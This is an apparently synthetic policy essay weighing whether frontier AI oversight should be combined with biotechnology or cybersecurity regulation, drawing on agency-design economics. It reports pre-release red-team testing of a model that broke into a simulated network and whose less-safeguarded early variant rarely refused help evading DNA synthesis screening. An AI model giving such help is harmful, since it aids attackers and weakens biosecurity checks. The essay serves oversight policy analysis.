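# Should one regulator oversee frontier AI together with biotechnology, neurotechnology or cybersecurity?

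## What would be combined and what forms a combination can take

Frontier AI oversight is the work governments do to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them, from causing serious harm. A single model can write software, advise on laboratory work and break into computer networks, so this work overlaps with fields that governments already regulate, above all cybersecurity and biotechnology and, less directly so far, neurotechnology. A government can create a single-mission agency, which is responsible only for AI, or it can bundle, which means giving one body legal responsibility for frontier AI and at least one other technology. The choice tends to be hard to reverse. Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future* that new institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and that their make-up constrains what governments can do later.

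GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, illustrates the choice. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. This gave outsiders good reason to test whether it could help with hacking and with pathogens, and two quite different organisations did.

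The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, did the hacking half of the testing. From November 10 to 13, it ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the cyber safeguards switched off, against a simulated company network that had good defences and no planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 runs. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the test, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence authority, reviewed the design.

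SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group with virologists on its team, did the biology half of the testing and had access from October 26. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests checked whether the model would help someone get past that screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early variant, with one layer of safeguards disabled, rarely refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along.

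The two findings led to different remedies. OpenAI fixed the biology problem by changing the model, while the NCSC responded to the hacking result by telling organisations to reassess their own resilience. A government could instead respond to a model that helps with pathogens by making gene synthesis companies screen better, and to a model that hacks by delaying its release. So who should test the model, and should the same body also regulate gene synthesis companies or the network security of a water utility?

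### What counts as frontier AI, and what overseeing it involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Which models qualify changes as models improve, so the category is awkward to write into law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" without defining it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order left the definition to a classified benchmarking process, due by August 1, which is based on a model's cyber capabilities. Taken literally, such a threshold could miss a model whose main danger is biological, so the definition can partly determine which fields are regulated together before anyone has debated the question.

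Oversight can also be organized around companies. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* focuses on overseeing developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This approach covers how a company trains, stores and guards its models, and it doesn't depend on any single capability score.

Oversight consists of setting standards, testing, licensing, inspecting, enforcing and responding to incidents. Setting standards has to come early because testers need to know what counts as a pass. In the United States, much of the standard-setting falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has agreements with companies that allow it to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps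 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Licensing goes further than testing because it requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409 only asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners" such as critical infrastructure firms, and companies may decline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework for testing models' hacking ability that August, and that this testing is also voluntary.

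Inspectors need the power to demand information that companies would prefer to keep. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for supervision, a strong version in which officials have information-gathering powers and wide discretion in using them. The article accepts that discretion is risky and defends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work. Enforcement is the power to make a company act. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), a House bill from July 2026 would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. Incident response begins with a report, and a White House task force is now building a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

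An organisation can do one of these tasks well and have no power to do the others. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department. AISI is not a regulator. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly kept AISI out of pre-release testing of its model Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for any of its models (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). A tester that relies on a company's consent can lose access however good its staff are.

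### The neighbouring fields

Cybersecurity oversight consists of requiring operators of important networks to protect their systems, warning them about new weaknesses and helping them recover from attacks. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding directives for civilian federal systems and offers tools and services to states and infrastructure operators. Much of this work involves updates, passwords and backups, and would be necessary even if AI did not exist.

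Biotechnology oversight covers much more than pathogens. Officials approve gene-edited crops and biological medicines, inspect laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and set expectations for how gene synthesis companies screen orders. An agency that took over the whole field would spend most of its time on products that have little to do with weapons or AI.

Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter nervous system activity, from brain implants for paralysed patients to consumer headsets. Medical regulators judge whether implants are safe and effective, while privacy and consumer authorities oversee what companies do with brain data. The main link to AI is the machine-learning software that decodes the recorded signals, though that software need not be a frontier model.

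### Employing biologists and regulating biology

Arguments about combining AI regulation with other fields often fail to distinguish an AI regulator that employs biologists from one that also regulates biology.

If a government adds twenty virologists to its AI agency, the agency can design a test of whether a model helps people work with pathogens, read the results and argue about them with OpenAI's scientists. It still cannot give orders to a gene synthesis company. AISI shows how much an agency can do by employing experts, without regulatory power. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 across several areas of national security and public safety, and it regulates none of them. SecureBio is a private group with no public authority, and its finding still led to a change in the model.

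An agency can also receive legal responsibility for two fields without having staff who understand both. Executive Order 14409 made the Treasury the lead agency for a clearinghouse on AI-related cyber vulnerabilities. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology objected, in remarks published by CIO Dive, that "neither AI nor cybersecurity are core competencies of the Treasury Department."

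Much of the case for combining oversight rests on pooled expertise, meaning specialists, laboratories or information that serve the oversight of more than one technology. But if too few people can assess a model's knowledge of virology, the AI agency can hire or borrow them, or pay for a shared laboratory, without changing who regulates DNA orders.

Hiring experts does not give an agency authority over companies in both fields. Suppose an AI model gives real help with pathogens. One official thinks its release should wait. Another thinks better screening by gene synthesis companies would address the danger at lower cost, both for this model and for the next ten. To compare these remedies and order the better one, a regulator needs power over both the AI company and the gene synthesis companies. A defender of bundling therefore has to show that such choices come up often and that two agencies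 in regular contact would handle them noticeably worse than one, while a defender of a separate AI agency has to show that regular contact would be enough.

A body can also combine several tasks within a single field, which is easy to confuse with bundling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so that no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes separate structures and funding for safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation. Both arguments would apply even to an agency that dealt only with AI. AISI, by contrast, performs one task, testing,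 across several fields.

### Five forms, from least to most combined

If the next model turned out to help with pathogens and also to break into hospital networks, each of five arrangements would assign responsibilities differently.

| Form | Who tests the model | Who can hold back the release | Who can tighten DNA screening or network rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agencies with a coordinating body | Each agency, in its own field | The AI agency | The biotechnology and cybersecurity agencies; the coordinating body can only urge |
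| An AI agency with secondees | The AI agency, with borrowed specialists | The AI agency | The agencies that lent the specialists |
| Separate agencies sharing a laboratory | The laboratory, on behalf of all of them | The AI agency | The biotechnology and cybersecurity agencies, using the same findings |
| One agency with separate bureaus and budgets | The AI bureau, with help from the others | The AI bureau, subject to the agency's head | The other bureaus, subject to the same head |
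| One fully merged agency | One common staff | The agency's leadership | The agency's leadership |

A coordinating body is a committee or office that aligns several agencies while each keeps its own powers. A recent example is the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in October 2026. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force agreed to commission a study covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and that it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Such a body can consider AI and biotechnology together, but if the agencies responsible for them disagree about who should act, it can do little more than try to persuade them. Stix adds that a coordinator tends to amplify what its members already agree on, that members with more resources can dominate the common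 position, and that larger groups take longer to reach an understanding before they act.

Secondees are officials whom one agency lends to another, bringing expertise without transferring legal powers. In the example, a virologist from the health ministry would spend two years in the AI agency, helping to test the model and advising on whether to delay it. The ministry would still make the rules for gene synthesis. Secondment is cheap and quick to reverse, but easy reversal is also a weakness, because a lending agency may want its best people back in a crisis. The US taskforce known as TRAINS is between a committee and a secondment scheme. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group chaired by the AI centre, with members such as the Energy Department's national laboratories, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health lending expertise and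 technical infrastructure. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part.

Several regulators can share a laboratory, relying on the same testers and findings but making separate decisions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something close to this for cyber testing: federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess frontier models, and government agencies would make the final decision. The centres already have the contracts, staff and secure facilities, though the Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would still add delay and expense. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want testing capacity across CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. (Their letter uses a newer name for CAISI, the Center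 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Testers can also share work across borders. UK AISI and the American CAISI jointly evaluated a Moonshot AI model for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and neither gained authority in the other's country.

Bundling in the strict sense starts when one agency covers several fields. In an agency with separate bureaus, the AI bureau and the biosecurity bureau each have their own staff, legal duties and budget, which the legislature sets. If the bureaus disagree over the pathogen finding, the head of the agency can order either remedy or both. The separate budgets are meant to keep the head from funding one bureau at another's expense.

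A fully merged agency has no separate divisions for each technology. Its staff might instead divide by task, with one team inspecting both AI laboratories and gene synthesis companies and another handling incidents of every kind. If a dangerous model appears, the leadership can move forty inspectors from DNA screening to AI in a week. It can also leave them there for years, and outsiders may find this hard to notice because DNA screening has no budget line of its own.

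In practice these forms overlap, as they do in today's American and European authorities. A 2024 framework from a group of US senators left open whether a coordinating body, an existing department or a new agency should be responsible for oversight.

### The arguments and the evidence that bears on them

Supporters of a combined regulator argue first that experts are scarce. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource, and they are increasingly concentrated in private companies. If the AI and cybersecurity agencies are competing for the same few hundred people, a single employer might use them better. That depends partly on how much the skills overlap, which experiments on AI in biology and cybersecurity can help measure. The histories of agencies that covered several fields can also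 show whether their specialists worked across them. A combined regulator should be compared with secondments and shared laboratories, since those pool expertise too.

Convergence risk is a danger that arises when two technologies are combined. For example, if an AI model helps someone get past DNA screening, an AI regulator might regard the screening as another agency's responsibility, and a biotechnology regulator might never see the model. Uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, can help estimate how large such dangers are, but not which agency would have caught them. Evidence on that has to come from how existing agencies, joined or separate, dealt with risks on the borders of their responsibilities.

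Companies would also gain a single contact point. OpenAI was dealing with SecureBio and AISI in the same weeks of November. Companies' own arrangements also separate biology from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with safeguards for both fields, and two separate programmes through which outside organisations can apply for the version meant for work in those fields. Evidence on whether one regulator would reduce the burden could come partly from past mergers of regulators and partly from companies' own testimony, although companies have an interest in the answer.

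The most common worry about a combined regulator is mission dilution, in which one duty loses attention, staff or money because the agency has others. This can happen without bad faith. Executive Order 14409, for example, assigned a long list of new tasks but relied on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service points out that this leaves the funding of several of them unclear. The most direct evidence on dilution comes from statistical comparisons of single-mission and multi-mission agencies. Budgets and staffing records from individual agencies can show how the neglect came about.

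Mission conflict is a different complaint, in which doing one duty well makes another harder, and more money would not fix it. The standard example is an agency that both promotes and polices an industry. In a less familiar example from frontier AI, a cyber-defence agency may want defenders to have the strongest hacking model as soon as possible, while an AI regulator may want to hold it back. Governments have split agencies over such conflicts before, and those cases offer evidence on whether separation helped.

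Critics also expect capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Lobbyists would have only one agency to target, and the largest AI companies could have more influence over it than any other firm it regulates. The Council on Foreign Relations piece describes a related danger in industry funding, citing credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. One could argue instead that several industries with clashing interests would keep one another in check. Economic and political theory can predict when each effect should dominate, and agency histories can test those predictions.

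Last, a combined agency is a single point of failure. A weak director, a budget cut or a mistaken judgment would affect every field at once, with no second agency to notice. Spies would also have a single target. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a body with pre-release access to every frontier laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about collecting sensitive model details in federal systems. Theory helps in assessing the value of backups and second opinions, and the record of past regulatory failures shows how often a second agency caught what the first had missed.

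Two more kinds of evidence bear on all of these arguments. Today's AI authorities show which forms governments can staff and run, though most are too new to have a record of preventing or missing disasters. Expert proposals show which designs informed people think are workable, and why, but they are predictions, and some come from companies that the new agency would regulate.

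## What economic and political theory predicts

Most of the theory about combined agencies grew out of a problem in the economics of employment. A principal gives work to an agent, sees only part of what the agent does, and has to decide what to reward. A legislature that sets up an AI regulator is in this position. It can count the models that officials tested, the deadlines they met and the fines they collected, but not the disasters they prevented, and it has no good way to tell whether a year without a disaster was due to skill or luck.

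### Why visible work crowds out the rest

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when only some of an employee's tasks are easy to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

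In the model, the employee divides attention among the tasks, and the cost of working depends only on the total, so attention to one task comes out of the others. The employer sees a noisy signal of performance and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each signal. The employee dislikes risk. A commission on a very noisy signal is therefore expensive, because the employer has to pay extra for exposing the employee to luck. The best contract maximises

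B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where t is the effort on each task, B the benefit to the employer, C the cost of effort to the employee, α the set of commissions, Σ the variance of the measurement errors and r the employee's dislike of risk. The last term is the price of that risk.

Rewarding one task therefore becomes less attractive as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. If an unmeasurable task matters enough, the best contract can be a flat wage, with no reward for measured performance. Regulators already pay mostly flat salaries, but incentives can still distort their work because legislatures reward and punish whole agencies through budgets, hearings and the scope of their powers, and tend to act on what they can see.

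An employer who can't reward a task can still make it more attractive by taking away the alternatives. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers should restrict side activities most severely where the main work is hardest to measure, which they offer as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies. This may be the best theoretical argument for a single-mission AI agency. A legislature that can't reward officials for preventing a disaster can at least avoid giving them other work, such as processing licence applications, that they could do instead.

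The same article works out how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical employees. The two should never share responsibility for a task, because the employer would then have to compensate both of them for bearing its risk. The tasks that are hardest to measure should all go to one employee, and the easiest to the other. The employee with the measurable tasks gets strong commissions and works harder. The other gets weak commissions and a lighter workload, and has no better-paid tasks to draw effort away from the ones that are hard to measure.

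For regulators, this implies grouping tasks by how easily outsiders can check them, rather than by technology. Success in preventing an AI-assisted pandemic and in preventing a pathogen's escape from a laboratory are both hard to measure, so one agency could reasonably do both. Approving gene-edited crops produces dated decisions that outsiders can count, so it belongs elsewhere, as does checking whether a water utility has installed its software updates. A single-mission AI agency would still have both kinds of work, because outsiders could see whether it published test results for every new model but not whether it thought about what the tests leave out.

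Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model caricatures how employers design jobs. They assume that an employer can group tasks in any way, although some tasks, such as working fast and working carefully, can't be given to different people. They also ignore the possibility that doing one task makes another easier. Supporters of bundling believe that someone who has just tested a model's knowledge of virology is better placed to set rules for DNA screening. If they are right, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out the main benefit of bundling.

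In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber applies this reasoning to government. He argues that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that also conflict with more measurable ones. Agencies do fine on a hard-to-measure goal if pursuing it helps with the rest of their work. When a legislature isn't sure whether an agency shares its aims, it monitors and rewards what it can measure, so even a perfectly loyal agency has reason to lean towards measurable work. The argument therefore doesn't depend on officials being lazy or corrupt.

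Biber's main case, the US Forest Service, suggests that such an agency can take decades to fix the problem by developing better measures. The service drew its staff largely from a profession and a culture centred on timber, and was slow to develop information about wildlife. But Biber also notes that parts of Congress kept asking for more timber, so perhaps the agency was doing what its principal wanted. An AI regulator's neglect of rare disasters could likewise start in the legislature, in which case reorganising agencies would not fix it.

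### Careers and the pull of a single mission

Officials on flat salaries still work hard, partly because they want a promotion, a second term or a better job elsewhere. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, shows how these career concerns can lead them to favour one task over another, even when society values both equally.

Suppose that an official's performance is talent multiplied by effort, x = θe. Nobody knows the official's talent, and future employers estimate it from x. If everyone assumes that the official ignores a task, performance on it reveals nothing about talent and doesn't affect future pay, so the official does best to ignore it. If everyone assumes instead that the official takes the task seriously, a poor result looks like poor talent, so the official has to put in the expected effort. Effort then settles where g′(e)·e = δθ̄, where g′(e) is the added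 burden of a little more effort, θ̄ is average talent and δ is the weight that the official gives to the future. Either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what people expect.

When an official has two tasks and a fixed amount of effort, putting all of it into either task sustains itself. An even split can too, but Tirole finds it fragile, because officials with even a slight private preference for one task will put all their effort into it. An even split is more stable when only success at both tasks would prove high ability. That might be true for a specialist in AI-designed pathogens, whose reputation depends on knowing both fields, but it wouldn't be for most of a combined agency's staff, who could build a good reputation in AI or biotechnology alone.

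Outsiders may also be unsure which mission an official is pursuing, a situation Tirole calls a fuzzy mission. If an official in a merged agency achieves little on AI testing in two years, a future employer can't tell whether they were bad at it or busy with crop approvals. Failure therefore harms the official's career prospects less and success helps them less, which weakens the incentive to work. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) developed this idea into a model of government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*. They conclude that pursuing several missions impairs officials' incentives, that fuzzy missions are worse still, and that agencies with several missions consequently receive less autonomy. The loss of autonomy may be the most damaging point for a merger, because a frontier AI regulator would need a lot of autonomy to react to a new model within days.

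The theory is a much stronger argument against a fully merged agency, where the same people move back and forth between DNA screening and model testing, than against milder forms of bundling. Dewatripont and colleagues also find that specialisation raises officials' incentives and that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission, but the specialists need not work in separate agencies for this to help. In an agency with separate bureaus, an AI evaluator can have an AI job title, an AI career ladder and a reputation among other AI evaluators, while the head of the agency still has authority over both fields.

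A clear mission also has drawbacks. Tirole notes that the mission everyone settles on need not be the one society would choose. For example, a government lawyer may maximise the number of cases won rather than pick the cases that make economic sense. He also cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that agencies with a strong mission give perfunctory attention to whatever lies outside it. Intelligence officers, in Wilson's account, worry too little about counterintelligence. Separate agencies could therefore neglect convergence risks such as AI that helps with gene synthesis, which would be at the edge of both an AI agency's mission and a biotechnology agency's.

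Bundling would move the boundaries between regulators inside one organisation, whose leaders also have limited attention. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) models an organisation that can either have people follow a fixed plan or let them adapt to events, in which case they must communicate to stay coordinated. When attention is scarce, the best organisation allows adaptation on only a few tasks, and those tasks perform better. We should therefore expect the head of a combined regulator to prioritise a few tasks, and it would be sensible to do so. The other tasks would run on fixed plans, which is tolerable for password rules but much less so for an AI model with abilities nobody has seen before.

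### An illustration with numbers

A hypothetical example shows how a saving from merger can weigh against the distortion. Let a be staff time spent on visible work, such as processing applications, and b staff time spent on preventing rare disasters. Suppose public value is √a + √b, so both kinds of work are useful, but each extra hour of either adds less than the one before.

Suppose two agencies, one for visible work and one for prevention, have 50 units of staff time each. Together they produce a public value of √50 + √50 = 14.14. If they merge, the head of the new agency controls all 100 units but gets credit mostly for visible work, and so maximises √a + ½√b, where a is the staff time spent on visible work and b is the time spent on prevention. The head gets the most credit when an extra unit of time would earn the same credit on either kind of work, which happens when a is four times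 b. The staff time is then split 80 to 20, and public value falls to √80 + √20 = 13.42.

Total value falls by only about 5%, even though prevention has lost 60% of its staff. Merging may also free some time, because the two agencies no longer run duplicate laboratories or ask the same companies the same questions. If this gives the merged agency the equivalent of about 111 units, total value returns to 14.14, but prevention still gets only 22 units. Prevention would get its old 50 only if the agency had the equivalent of 250 units, and removing duplicated work could not plausibly free that much time.

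The half weight is arbitrary, so it is worth seeing what other weights would do.

| Weight the head gives to prevention | Split of 100 units (visible / prevention) | Public value | Units needed to match two agencies on total value | Units needed to restore prevention to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distortion) | 50 / 50 | 14.14 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 61 / 39 | 14.06 | 101 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 13.42 | 111 | 250 |
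| 0.25 | 94 / 6 | 12.13 | 136 | 850 |

A merger breaks even if it saves little more than 1% when the weight is 0.8, but it has to save 36% when the weight is 0.25. The last column grows much faster, so a merger can pass an overall cost-benefit test while badly weakening the work that motivated people to regulate frontier AI. How much this matters depends on whether √b describes disaster prevention well. If a monitoring team needs 40 people to function at all, cutting it to 20 does far more harm than the formula implies.

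If the law protects the prevention budget, a merger can produce more public value than either separate agencies or an unprotected merger. Suppose the merger frees 11 units and the law reserves 50 for prevention. The other 61 go to visible work, and public value is √61 + √50, or about 14.9. This is the reasoning behind separate bureaus with their own budget lines. However, a budget line protects only money and headcount, so a determined agency head could still assign the best people to the visible work.

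This result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the example puts all the visible work in one agency and all the prevention in the other, whereas actual proposals divide agencies by technology. If an AI agency and a biotechnology agency each have 50 units of staff, and each head already undervalues prevention by half, both will assign 40 units to visible work and 10 to prevention. Merging them gives 80 and 20, the same totals as before, so any saving comes without a loss of prevention. Merging does harm when a field full of rare dangers joins a field full of routine decisions. Second, the example assumes that the prevention agency was given 50 units to begin with. A legislature that undervalues prevention as much as the agency head does would have given it 20.

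### What dividing power can gain

*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) analyses how to divide several goals among several possible agencies. As Biber summarises it, Ting argues that many odd-looking assignments of government work make sense as ways to separate conflicting tasks. Congress did this when it took nuclear safety away from the agency that also developed nuclear power. Biber describes such splitting as the remedy that economists and political scientists propose most often, but thinks its role is limited. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land would be silly, because a decision by one would constantly constrain the others. They would need a coordinator, which would then face the same conflict between tasks.

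A dispute over a frontier model can resemble the one over that piece of land. If an AI regulator wants to delay a model and a cyber-defence agency wants defenders to have it, they are arguing over a single release date. Splitting the agencies lets each argue its side wholeheartedly but doesn't settle the date.

Disputes between separate regulators can be useful. Tirole suggests that governments may do well to let officials advocate for particular causes, as opposing lawyers do in court, because each side then finds information that a neutral body would have little reason to look for. A combined agency might settle the same dispute in private, and the legislature would hear only the compromise.

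Protecting against capture is another reason to divide power. In Tirole's account, capture is possible because officials know more than the politicians who supervise them, so they can disclose facts that suit an industry and withhold others. One defence is to make decisions by fixed rules, which leave officials little discretion to favour an industry. This is hard to do for frontier AI, where fixed rules go out of date quickly and some proposals would give regulators wide discretion.

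Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, analysed another defence, which is to divide oversight between regulators. A regulator that knows everything about a company could hide a lot on the company's behalf. If two regulators each know only a part, each could hide less, and the company has to make a deal with both. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, report a simpler version of the argument, in which interest groups facing several agencies must spread their lobbying and so pay more for influence.

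Whether separate agencies guard against capture depends on whose approval a company needs. Suppose a company has a one in five chance of winning over any given regulator, independently of the others. With one regulator, it succeeds 20% of the time. If it needs approval from two, it succeeds 4% of the time. But if approval from either is enough, it succeeds 36% of the time, which is worse than having one regulator. So this argument for separate agencies is an argument for giving more than one agency a veto, or at least the information and standing to object. Any protection a broad agency gets from conflicts among the industries it regulates disappears if the AI company is much richer than the other companies, or if all of them want less regulation.

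Similar arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, argued that duplication in government is not always wasteful. He drew on engineering, where a backup part can make a system far more reliable than any of its parts. If two reviewers each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred will get past both.

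A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' errors are independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose they belong to separate agencies but rely on the same laboratory, and half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot in its tests. Both will then miss about five dangerous models in a hundred, which removes most of the benefit of a second review. This weakens the case for shared laboratories as a compromise, because pooling expertise makes second opinions less independent. Reviewers may also be less careful when they know that someone else is checking. If each misses three dangerous models in ten, the pair will miss nine in a hundred even if their errors are independent, hardly better than the ten missed by one careful reviewer.

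Landau also differs here from Holmstrom and Milgrom, in whose model two people never share responsibility for a task. They treat the two employees' work as interchangeable, so a second person adds cost but no new insight. Landau's case for backups is strongest when one person can catch what the other would overlook. The economists' assumption seems about right for routine inspections, but a second, differently trained group looks worth paying for when the task is to judge whether a new model could help to cause a pandemic.

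### What division costs, and how agencies can coordinate

Freeman and Rossi, two law professors, give the fullest account of the drawbacks of having several agencies share a field. The agencies spend time on disputes over jurisdiction, build duplicate systems and sometimes work at cross-purposes with partial information. Companies face inconsistent rules. Legislators find it harder to see who is responsible, and in extreme cases nobody acts. But the government may also get better expertise, useful competition between agencies and a backup if one agency fails.

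These problems vary with how the legislature divides the work. If two agencies have the same function, such as testing models for hacking ability, the main danger is duplication. If they have neighbouring functions, such as overseeing AI companies and overseeing gene synthesis companies, gaps are the greater worry. Agencies might also have different missions and need each other only for particular tasks. Or the law might require every agency to agree before a company can act, which gives each a veto. Freeman and Rossi think this last arrangement creates the most severe collective action problems. It also gives the best protection against capture in the arithmetic above, so a legislature can't have that level of protection without accepting some risk of paralysis.

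Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies removes the need for coordination. They accept that some mergers are clearly sensible, but argue that a large one mostly turns disputes between agencies into disputes inside an agency. Somebody still has to decide whether the AI staff or the biosecurity staff get the next twenty posts. After a merger, one person can settle that dispute, but fewer outsiders will see how it was settled.

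They prefer to keep the existing agencies and make them work together, using tools of increasing strength. For the AI model that helps with pathogens, the weakest tool allows the AI agency to consult the biotechnology agency before clearing the release. A stronger one requires it to consult, and a still stronger one requires it to answer the biotechnology agency's objections in public. The law can go further by making the biotechnology agency's view the default, or by forbidding the release without its consent. Agencies can also sign agreements about who does what, or write a single rule together, as the US environmental and road safety agencies did for cars. A president can also pressure agencies to coordinate.

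Biber describes a similar range, from an agency that lobbies another to an agency that regulates another. The US Fish and Wildlife Service is near the regulating end because it can obstruct other agencies' projects that threaten endangered species. He argues that stronger powers do more for the neglected goal but also bring more litigation and delay. The same trade-off seems to apply to AI. A biosecurity agency that can only comment on model releases will be overridden whenever the AI agency is in a hurry. If it can block releases, it will sometimes do so over a risk that better DNA screening would handle.

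Freeman and Rossi's optimism about coordination calls for some caution, because Freeman had worked in the White House on several of the initiatives the article describes, and the examples of coordination that get written about are likely to be the better ones. Still, the article clarifies that a merger has to work better than two separate agencies with a legal duty to consult each other and respond.

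Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, who study the governance of new technologies, have proposed a lighter instrument called a governance coordinating committee. It would follow one technology, look for gaps and overlaps among the public and private bodies already working on it, and press them to act without taking over their powers. In 2018 they called for an international committee of this kind for AI. Stix thinks such a body is appealing because it could serve as neutral ground and as a sort of back office that saves its members work. A committee can tell two agencies that neither is monitoring AI-assisted gene synthesis, but the theories above suggest that this gap may exist because of what legislatures reward the agencies for, which a committee can't change.

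### Centralisation and public accountability

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked a related question about international bodies in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. They count political power and efficiency as advantages of a central institution. The disadvantages they list are the risk that it will be slow and brittle, and the difficulty of getting countries to join while keeping the rules strict. They say its design determines whether it stops companies and states from shopping for the friendliest forum, and whether it coordinates policy better than separate institutions could by themselves.

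Most of this also applies to a national regulator, except the worry about participation, because a legislature can compel companies to take part. The concern about brittleness applies best, as it is close to the worry about a single point of failure. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a poor structure could be worse than fragmentation. Frontier AI and the screening of DNA orders might count as a coherent set, but frontier AI and the whole of biotechnology, including crops and medicines, probably wouldn't.

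Some writers would divide oversight much further and move part of it out of government. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. These regulators would compete on how well and how cheaply they achieve the outcomes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make private oversight voluntary. Companies that submit to a certifying body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball argues that a centralised government regulator is a poor choice on both practical and political grounds, and considers multiple certifying bodies essential so that different approaches can compete.

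Competition lets legislators compare one regulator with another, which they can't do with a lone agency. Tirole notes that government agencies are hard to judge partly because most have no rival at home. But these schemes let companies choose their regulator, so approval from any one is enough, as in the arithmetic above. Clark and Hadfield take this danger seriously and discuss the credit-rating agencies of 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and Hadfield was also affiliated with it, so the proposal came partly from inside an industry it would regulate.

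Clark and Hadfield object to pure self-regulation because it escapes political accountability. Accountability requires outsiders who can tell a good regulator from a bad one, which is easier in a familiar field. People know food and air travel well enough to have a rough idea of what failure by a food or aviation regulator looks like, but few have any such idea about frontier AI. Legislators may lack it too. Clark and Hadfield say the congressional hearings on Cambridge Analytica, a company that used personal data in political campaigns, showed how little the questioners understood.

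This gives a modest argument for adding AI to an established regulator, because the public could judge at least part of the agency's work and might infer something about the rest. That inference could easily be wrong, since an agency with a good record on medical devices might be failing at AI, and its reputation would make the failure harder to notice. Separate reporting on each field would reduce this risk if someone outside the agency could understand the AI report.

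### The quantities that theory leaves open

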